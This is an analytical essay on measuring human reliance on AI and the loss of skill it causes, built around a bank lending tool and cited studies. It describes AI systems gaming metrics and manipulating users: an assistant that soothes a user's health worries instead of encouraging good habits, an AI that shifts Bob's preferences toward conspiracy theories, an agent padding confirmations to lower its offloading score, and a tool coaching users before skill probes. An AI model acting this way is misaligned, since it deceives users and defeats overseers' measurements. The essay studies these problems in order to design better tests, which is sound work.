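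An average like this is a poor guide where one failure can be disastrous. Park and colleagues cite simulator research in which 38% to 44% of airline pilots who did little manual flying failed basic tasks of situational awareness. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up well, but they had become worse at the thinking that automation had fully taken over. An examiner who tested only their hand-flying would have passed them. A diagnostic aid could similarly leave doctors expert at operating the camera but less careful in searching the picture.

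Dependable tools do worse on this criterion in one respect, because their users get less practice working without them. In Park and colleagues' simulations, periodic AI failures raised human skill 2.7-fold because people had to practise during them. An aid that fails once in ten years causes less trouble than one that fails every month, but its users will be less ready when it does fail. People can also practise on purpose, so this isn't a reason to make tools fail.

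The general assistant does better here than one might expect, because users can switch to another company's assistant if one goes down. But a second assistant gives little protection against an error that both make, and users would have to notice the error before they thought of switching.

### Noticing the AI's errors

Someone who has forgotten long multiplication can still see that 19 × 21 is not 3,990, because 20 × 20 is only 400. Checking a calculator's answer takes much less skill than doing the calculation by hand, so users can lose most of their arithmetic skill and still catch a mistyped number.

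In lending and diagnosis, checking the work takes nearly as much skill as doing it. When the loan officer and the AI disagreed, the AI was wrong 54% of the time before her skills declined and only 24% of the time afterwards. She is now right to give her own doubts less weight, and her reliance score reflects this, but it doesn't reflect the bank's loss of a useful warning about the AI's errors.

Requiring every user to be able to check everything would be too strict. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, compares dependence on AI with dependence on a good doctor or an encyclopedia. People may rely on such sources without being able to verify them, provided that the sources are reliable and the trust is "suitably sensitive to this reliability". Patients miss most of their doctors' mistakes, but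 licensing boards and second opinions catch some of them. Similarly, the bank could let the loan officer's skill lapse if a reviewer who still understood small firms regularly checked the AI's work.

That solution may not work for a general assistant. If nearly everyone used it for most of their thinking, the reviewers would depend on it too.

### Endorsement by a person the AI has changed

The constitution accepts reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection", such as when someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. Most people would also endorse relying on AI for long division. With a diagnostic aid, the user's endorsement isn't enough, because a doctor might be happy to lose a skill while patients bear the risk.

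The general assistant is a harder case because long use may change what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly, but she is truly satisfied and endorses a result that would have horrified her earlier self.

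To analyse such cases, the paper extends the standard mathematical model of decision-making so that an AI's actions can change the way a person scores outcomes. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them but will start to once he sees one. He scores the first at −100 and each later one at +100. An AI that adds up his scores as he gives them will therefore show him the theories, and so change what he wants, whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

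Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count. The table applies each answer to someone who used to enjoy working things out, now leaves most thinking to an assistant, and is content.

| Preferences that count | Verdict on the change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those at the start | Against | Blocks legitimate changes of mind |
| Those at each moment | In favour, if the contentment lasts | Later approval can outweigh early objections, as with Bob |
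| Those at the end | In favour | Gives the AI a free hand to shape them |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Probably against | Gives up on improvements the AI could bring |
| Those at each moment, but the AI may not alter their natural course | Against | Often leaves the AI able to do almost nothing |
| Those at the present step only | In favour, if each handover saves effort | Ignores slow harm |
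| One set chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
| All that the person could come to have | Against | Often permits only inaction |

Relying on the original preferences can also harm people. Derek, another of the paper's examples, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

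The last row, the paper's own proposal, allows an AI to influence a person only if every version of that person would find the result at least as good as having no AI. Carroll and colleagues concede that this is often too cautious to be useful. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes from their result that robustness across preferences becomes trivial without a further view of how to evaluate preference changes.

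Reliance metrics that adjust to the user's ability have much the same weakness as judging an AI by the user's final preferences, because the AI may have changed the standard used to judge it. A better formula would not remove the problem, because we cannot tell from the numbers alone which standpoint is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that attaching a different story to the same numbers can make the influence on Bob seem desirable.

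Krook goes further and rejects contentment as a defence. Krook argues that even if an AI acted in humanity's best interests, people would still lose control over their own lives, and no reward could compensate for that. Krook compares the defence to American slaveholders' claim that the people they enslaved were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

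The comparison with slavery suggests only that contentment is weak evidence when people have no way out. It doesn't show that choosing to depend on a tool resembles slavery, and other benefits could clearly make up for losing the ability to do long division. A contented user's endorsement should count for more if they could still manage without the assistant, because continuing to use it is then a real choice. The endorsement criterion therefore depends partly on how well people cope without the AI.

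### What developers say about acceptable reliance

Anthropic's constitution makes exceptions for people who have said they want to improve their own abilities, and for cases where Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support, which is close to asking how they would manage without Claude.

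Under the constitution, influence is also a likely sign of manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing it or would expect the person to be upset to learn of it. The bank could apply a similar test by considering whether its staff would object if they learned that their reliance scores had risen because they could no longer judge small firms. The test would work best before the change, because staff who had lost interest in small firms might not mind.

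OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) aimed to "maximize users’ autonomy and ability to use and customize the tool", which is easily compatible with heavy reliance. The current version, from 29 October 2026, makes human agency one of five core values. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it also adds principles meant to strengthen people's capacity to understand, choose and act. An update in August had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. That section should help users match their trust to the model's reliability.

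The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version tells the model to check with users when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection. Asking in advance reduces the risk that the assistant has already shaped the user's answer. But skill loss comes from thousands of requests, each of which may be reasonable on its own. Both companies describe aims rather than achievements, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

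### The same score with different verdicts

The criteria largely agree about calculators, once the withdrawal test accounts for how rarely calculators fail. They can conflict over a diagnostic aid that finds more disease overall but leaves doctors less able to catch its mistakes. They conflict most over the general assistant. It might improve a person's work and have their full approval, but leave nobody able to tell when it is wrong.

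A reliance score can contribute little to these judgements, as three members of the bank's staff show. All are 60% accurate on their own and accept every recommendation. The trainee was never more accurate. The planner used to be 85% accurate, but agreed in advance to let the skill decline after the bank appointed a skilled reviewer who could also take over in an outage. The loan officer's accuracy also fell from 85%, but she didn't notice the decline and has no such backup.

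| | Trainee | Planner | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the appropriate reliance level | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final accuracy compared with never having had the AI | 22.5 points higher | 2.5 points lower, before counting time saved | 2.5 points lower, before counting time saved |
| If the AI fails | No worse than before | The reviewer takes over | Accuracy falls to 60%, where it used to be 85% |
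| Who can catch the AI's errors | The trainee, as poorly as ever | The reviewer | The loan officer, much less well than before |
| Endorsement | Likely | Given in advance | Nobody asked |

Of the three, only the loan officer's score is clearly gaming, if the bank chose the tool because of that score. The planner's case depends on what the bank does with the hours saved. To tell the three cases apart, the bank would need to know how skilled each person used to be, what they agreed to, and who could step in. Their reliance scores include none of this information.

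## Tests and training objectives that resist the problem

To find out what its lending tool has done to these three people, the bank can most simply recompute their scores with one change at a time. It can use the user's original skill, the original task mix, or answers checked by someone else instead of the user's own marking. A gain that comes from a better AI should remain after each change.

### Where a gain came from

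The gap between the loan officer's actual and appropriate reliance dropped from 60 points to zero when her accuracy fell to 60%. If the bank instead compares the AI's answers with the ones she would have given in her first year, the gap is 60 points again, so none of the improvement came from the AI.

The table applies the same check to other changes. In the last row, the developer has raised the AI's accuracy on small firms from 70% to 92%, so the AI is now more accurate than she ever was on both kinds of loan.

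| What changed | Gap reported | Gap with her original skill | Gap with the original task mix | Gap with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her accuracy fell to 60% | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Personal loans rose from 50% to 90% | 14 | 14 | 60 | 60 |
| Both of these | 0 | 14 | 0 | 60 |
| The AI improved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When skill and task mix change together, restoring one at a time can be misleading. Restoring her skill reopens the gap by only 14 points and restoring the task mix doesn't reopen it at all, although the two changes together account for all 60 points. The bank can estimate each change's share by averaging its effect over the two possible orders. Her loss of skill would have closed the gap by 60 points if it came first and by 14 if it came second, an average of 37. The change in task mix accounts for the other 23.

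Independent answers matter most when users mark the AI's answers themselves. The loan officer's own marks, for example, did not show the harm done by the update that made errors harder to spot.

The bank can rerun a saved version of the AI on any application, but it cannot retest the loan officer as she was a year ago. So it has to record her skill before it deploys the tool, ideally by storing her unaided answers to a set of past applications with known outcomes. It can then run each new version of the AI on those applications and compare its answers with her stored ones. If the bank did not do this, its old loan files may help because they contain decisions she made before the tool arrived, but there are no such files for someone who has always worked with the tool.

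Recomputing the score identifies the source of a gain, but the bank still has to judge whether the change was a good one.

### Unaided probe tasks and comparison groups

To measure skill after deployment, the bank needs tasks that people do without the AI. Huang and Vishnoi warn that the work people choose to do alone gives a biased estimate. If the loan officer kept only the easiest applications for herself, she would look more skilled than she is. They recommend probe tasks chosen at random from the same kind of work as the other tasks.

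They also use invented data to show how probes could give an early warning. Over four periods of 50 tasks, a learner's delegation rises from 20% to 38% and their estimated skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60, while the AI's skill is 0.80. Fitting the model to these figures gives a decay rate of about 2.4 and puts the learner, from the first period, on the side of the boundary that leads to zero skill. By a reliance metric, though, delegating more would have looked sensible in that period, because the AI lost 0.04 per task and the learner lost 0.09.

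Smaller declines take more probes to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loan officer's fall from 85% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need about 50 probes before the fall and 50 after. At 20 minutes per probe, each set would take her about 17 hours. But a drop from 71% to 69% on small firms was enough to make her over-reliance disappear from the score, and detecting it would take more than 8,000 small-firm probes before and again after. The bank could pool probes from many staff, but it would then learn only their average change.

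Probes can also reduce accuracy where the AI is better than the user. The bank can limit this by running the AI after she has submitted her answer and sending any disagreement to a reviewer. The bank shouldn't tell her which applications it will check this way, or she may answer those carelessly.

To tell whether the AI caused a fall in probe results, the bank needs a randomly chosen comparison group that works without the AI. Any other changes at the bank, such as a heavier workload, would affect both groups. A heavier workload may explain some of the decline among the Polish colonoscopy doctors. A comparison group can also reveal skills that newcomers never acquire.

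The drawback is that some trainees have to work without help. A trainee in the comparison group would make 225 more errors per 1,000 applications than one who accepted every recommendation. The bank could reduce these extra errors by introducing the tool at one branch after another, so that each branch serves as a comparison for a few months, but it would then learn little about skills that take longer to fade.

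### Fixed tasks and independent scoring

A fixed task set, such as the same 500 personal and 500 small-firm applications every time, protects against steering. But it goes out of date as lending conditions change, and a developer who has seen it can tune the AI to it. Fresh applications in fixed proportions avoid both problems if the bank can find enough small firms. If the tool has been discouraging small firms, those that still apply may be unusual.

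Independent scoring protects against signals that hide errors. The reviewer has to check a random sample of the recommendations that users accepted, not only the ones they questioned. If the loan officer notices 75 of the AI's 175 errors and accepts the other 925 recommendations, a sample of 50 accepted recommendations contains about five errors on average. Reviewers are expensive, though, and repayment records may take years to arrive. A reviewer who uses the same AI may miss the same errors.

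Ibrahim and colleagues want researchers to judge reliance by what happens to the user after a suitable delay. The result can be immediate for a factual question, but may take days or weeks to appear for advice or a plan. They suggest calling it over-reliance when someone relies on a language model and doesn't achieve the result they wanted. By that definition, the loan officer over-relies on the AI in 175 of every 1,000 applications both before and after her skill declines, so the decline cannot improve her score. The drawback is that errors people had no way of avoiding also count as over-reliance.

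The same researchers recommend recording whether people check a model's claims, for example by opening the sources it cites. Heavy reliance with little checking may be a warning sign even when conventional metrics look good. Checking is easy to measure, but measuring it doesn't show whether the people who check can still recognise an error.

### Reliance drills

Planned errors can test that ability. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose that organisations secretly make an AI's advice worse and see whether users notice. An investigator can edit the advice by hand or instruct a language model to mislead. In one example, GPT-4o Mini usually answered a question about heart sounds correctly, but with a hidden instruction to mislead, it named the wrong disorder and gave a plausible reason. Hunter and colleagues compare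 the drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff.

Before the drill, the investigator decides what kind of error to plant and assesses the risk. Afterwards, the investigator checks for harm and follows up with people who missed the error. A first failure might lead to a warning, and repeated failures to a training course. If many people fail, the organisation may need to change how it makes decisions, or even remove the AI.

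The loan officer accepts everything, so she would fail a drill both in her first year and after her skill had faded. For someone who does examine the advice, a series of drills could reveal a decline in skill, as long as the planted errors stay equally difficult. But Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem the person would solve better alone. Under that definition, accepting an error would count against a skilled user but might not count against the same user after a loss of skill, which could hide the decline. The bank could avoid this by planting errors that most of its staff caught before the tool arrived, and keeping that standard.

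Drills can do harm if nobody stops a planted error in time. Hunter and colleagues suggest that a manager schedule them so they do not coincide with medical emergencies, and that where mistakes could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command, organisations run them only in a separate training environment. Staff may become anxious, start rejecting good advice, or switch to an unmonitored AI. A drill also makes the AI look less reliable than it is, as the robot did when it deliberately failed with the bottles, so the bank would need to tell people afterwards which errors it had planted. The paper proposes drills but does not test how well they work.

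### Offloading Score

Probes and drills interrupt people's work. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimate reliance from ordinary work instead. Their software records keystrokes, clicks and screenshots and divides the work into steps. A language model then picks out the steps that involved an AI and estimates how an average person would have done each one without it. If the work took *n* steps with the AI and would have taken *m* without it, the score is

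(*m* − *n*)/*m*.

Suppose a programmer takes 100 steps, ten of them with an AI's help, and each of those ten would otherwise have taken six steps. Without the AI, the job would take 90 + 60 = 150 steps. The AI saves 50 of those, so the score is 50/150, or 33%.

The researchers tested the score on 40 freelance developers who built small web applications, half with a one-hour limit and half with a four-hour limit. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure. Consistent with this, the average score was higher in the one-hour group, at 0.45 compared with 0.31. Simpler measures, such as the share of code that came from the AI, did not differ significantly between the groups.

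The score was worse at predicting whether people understood their own programs. Each developer answered ten questions about how their program worked. The correlation between offloading and recall was −0.145, so offloading accounted for about 2% of the variation in recall, and in a group this small the correlation could easily be due to chance. It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out a cluster of 11 people, about 30% of the group, who had offloaded a lot but still had good recall. Leaving them out was bound to strengthen the correlation because they did not fit the pattern.

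Five of those 11 said they had used the AI for features they did not know how to build, and Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that they were using it to learn. If so, one person could be gaining skill while another with the same offloading score is losing it, and only a direct test of understanding would show the difference.

Since the score compares the user with an average person, it cannot improve just because the user has become less skilled. The researchers suggest using it to train AI agents that discourage over-reliance, but it has other weaknesses as a target. For example, an agent could lower the programmer's score by asking for 50 trivial confirmations. These would add 50 steps to both totals, and the score would fall from 33% to 25% without the programmer doing any more of the thinking.

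### Training that ignores changes in the user

A developer can also change the training so that an AI gains less reward by changing its users. Krueger and colleagues tried this with a method called context swapping, which breaks the link between a learner's influence and its later reward. For example, 100 learners might train in 100 copies of the same environment, with each learner moving to another copy after every step. If a learner gives up some reward to improve future conditions, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. This puts the first learner at a disadvantage, because selection compares the learners with one another.

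Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its normal level in both unit tests. It was less effective with small populations and frequent selection. With ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was still as high as 20%. It also did not work well in the simulated news service, the experiment closest to a real product.

Moving staff between two versions of the lending tool every day works in the same way. Version B could no longer score higher by eroding skill, but everyone would still lose the skill. Krueger and colleagues stress that a behaviour may still happen by accident after the incentive for it is removed. They often prefer removing the incentive to rewarding an AI for keeping people as they are, since people should be able to change their preferences in response to good arguments.

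Farquhar, Carey and Everitt have proposed path-specific objectives, a more selective approach that gives an AI no credit for gains it makes by changing the user's state. For the lending tool, this could mean calculating the reward as if the loan officer's accuracy had stayed at 85%. Version B would then have an excess reliance of 60 points, the same as version A, and would gain nothing from her decline. In effect, the developer would build the check that uses her original skill into the reward.

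This requires estimating what her skill would have been without the tool. The developer also has to decide which parts of her state to hold constant. If the calculation held her skill constant but used her actual beliefs about the AI, the AI could still be rewarded for misleading signals. It would get no reward for an honest warning that improved her beliefs if everything about her were held constant.

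### Rewarding unaided skill

Training does not encourage a tool to teach if the reward ignores what users learn. One solution is to add users' unaided skill to the reward, but the weight it needs depends on what else the reward contains. In the year-long test, version A leaves staff 25 points more accurate on their own than version B does, but with 60 points more excess reliance. If the bank rewards skill and penalises excess reliance, version A gets the higher reward only if each point of skill counts for more than 2.4 points of excess reliance. If the bank replaces the reliance penalty with a reward for final accuracy, any positive weight on skill favours version A, because both versions have a final accuracy of 82.5%.

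Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) showed in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that changing an AI's explanations can help people learn without much effect on their performance. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for each of a series of fictional characters. They answered five questions alone, then 14 in one of several conditions, and then five more alone. The simulated AI gave the right answer about 71% of the time.

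In one condition, the AI's explanation listed the reasons for its choice. In another, a contrastive explanation compared the AI's choice with the mistake people were most likely to make, as predicted by a model trained on other people's answers. For a 62-year-old woman who wanted more muscle and flexibility, it mentioned that many people would choose resistance training and explained why pilates would do more for her flexibility. In a third version, participants answered first, and the AI then compared its choice with theirs.

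The table shows the main results for the 628 people in the analysis. The final test scores are adjusted for differences in first-test scores, and over-reliance is the share of wrong suggestions that people followed.

| Condition | Accuracy during the 14 questions | Over-reliance | Final test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | No AI to follow | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
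| Contrastive, predicted mistake | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrastive, after the person's own answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who had seen contrastive explanations with a predicted mistake scored eight points higher on the final test than those who had seen ordinary explanations, a significant difference. The two groups' accuracy with the AI did not differ significantly, and they over-relied on it equally, so a team comparing the explanations by over-reliance would have missed the difference in learning. Asking participants how competent they felt would not have revealed it either, because their answers did not correlate with how much they had learned.

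Whether predicting the mistake was essential is less clear. When the explanation used a randomly chosen alternative, people scored 41% on the final test, and the difference from 47% was only marginally significant. The comparison with the group without AI is also less reliable than the comparison between explanations, because Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% with the AI but did not apply this rule to the group without it. This may have made the AI groups look more skilled. The experiment took place in one session, so the learning may not have lasted.

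The researchers see contrastive explanations as one of several kinds of help a system could choose from to suit the person and situation. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from records of past decisions instead of live trial and error, could train a system to make that choice to improve either accuracy or learning. Optimising for learning would require records that include people's unaided results, because records of accepted and rejected advice alone would not show which kind of help had taught people anything.

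### Practice requirements and the cost of withholding help

Another approach is to make people delegate less. Huang and Vishnoi add three interventions to their model. In the first, learners cut back on delegating twice as fast when the AI does worse than they do, which allows more of them to reach full skill. But learners in the model see the AI do worse only while they are more skilled than it, so this does not help those who start out less skilled and are heading for the low-skill state.

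The second intervention adds friction to each delegated task, such as an extra step in the interface. This has the same effect on delegation as making the AI less skilled. For example, if the AI's skill is 0.5, friction of 0.11 makes people delegate as if it were 0.4. With a decay rate of 2, this moves the balance point from 33% delegation to 43%, so beginners can safely use the AI more. The third intervention penalises AI-generated work that a teacher detects, which discourages delegation in the same way.

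A reliance metric based on current performance can count such protection as under-reliance. With the added penalty, a learner with skill 0.45 would gradually delegate less, although the AI would still do each task better today.

An organisation can also require people to practise. Park and colleagues write that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most human capability, but their simulation results do not support this. Average skill started at about 0.8, and the AI's capability was 0.9.

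| Tasks done without AI | Average skill at the end | Share of starting skill |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.218 | 27% |
| 20% | 0.305 | 38% |
| 30% | 0.418 | 52% |
| 40% | 0.528 | 66% |

The 20% rule left people with almost twice as much skill as no rule, but they still lost most of their original skill. How much they keep depends on how quickly they forget. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, someone who always does 20% of tasks alone settles at a skill of only 0.11 with the default decay rate of 2. They would keep more than half of full skill only if the decay rate were below 0.25. Neither model provides a reliable figure for a real workplace. As a practical precedent, Park and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that pilots do more manual flying when their workload is low.

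The effect of practice on the number of right decisions depends on which tasks people do alone and how much skill they still have. If the loan officer still has her original skill and handles 200 small-firm applications herself, the bank makes 40 more right decisions, because she is better at them than the AI. If she handles 200 personal loans herself, it makes 30 fewer. Once her accuracy has fallen to 60%, the bank makes 20 fewer right decisions when she handles 200 small-firm applications alone. The bank therefore makes more right decisions if she practices before her skill fades, when it has little reason to think she needs to.

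Trainees do not have an easy option like this. If half of the applications were personal loans, a trainee who is 60% accurate on every kind of loan would get 45 more wrong for every 200 they handled alone. Whether the practice is worth these errors depends on how much they learn from it and how long they stay at the bank. A reviewer could catch some of the errors, but that would take time.

### Teaching to the probes

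If a training target includes unaided skill, an optimiser can raise scores on the probes that measure it without making people more skilled. A lending tool that could predict the next probe might coach the loan officer the day before, and one that had seen the test cases might teach her the answers. She could also consult a different AI during the probe, as students apparently did in unsupervised tests on ALEKS.

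The bank can make this harder by using new cases, choosing the times at random and supervising some of the probes. It can also keep a second set of probes that never affects the tool's reward. If results improve on the first set but not on the second, the tool is probably teaching users only what helps on the first set. The second set stops being a useful check once the bank also uses it to choose between versions of the tool.

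Developers and staff can also game the record of original skill. A developer rewarded for improvement since the first test benefits from low first scores. The developer might favour users who have the most to learn, or give the first test before people understand the task. Staff may also underperform on purpose if they expect the bank to judge them against that test later.

A reward that ignores changes in the user avoids these problems because it contains no measure of skill to game, but it also can't reward teaching. In the exercise experiment, raw accuracy with the AI was 58% with ordinary explanations and 56% with contrastive ones. An optimiser that counted only that accuracy would have kept the ordinary explanations and discarded the contrastive ones, which taught people more.

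One compromise is to leave users' skill out of the training reward and have people look at the results of unaided probes before deciding which finished version to release. This still selects for good probe results, but a bank that compares two or three versions a year selects for them much less strongly than a training algorithm that makes thousands of updates.
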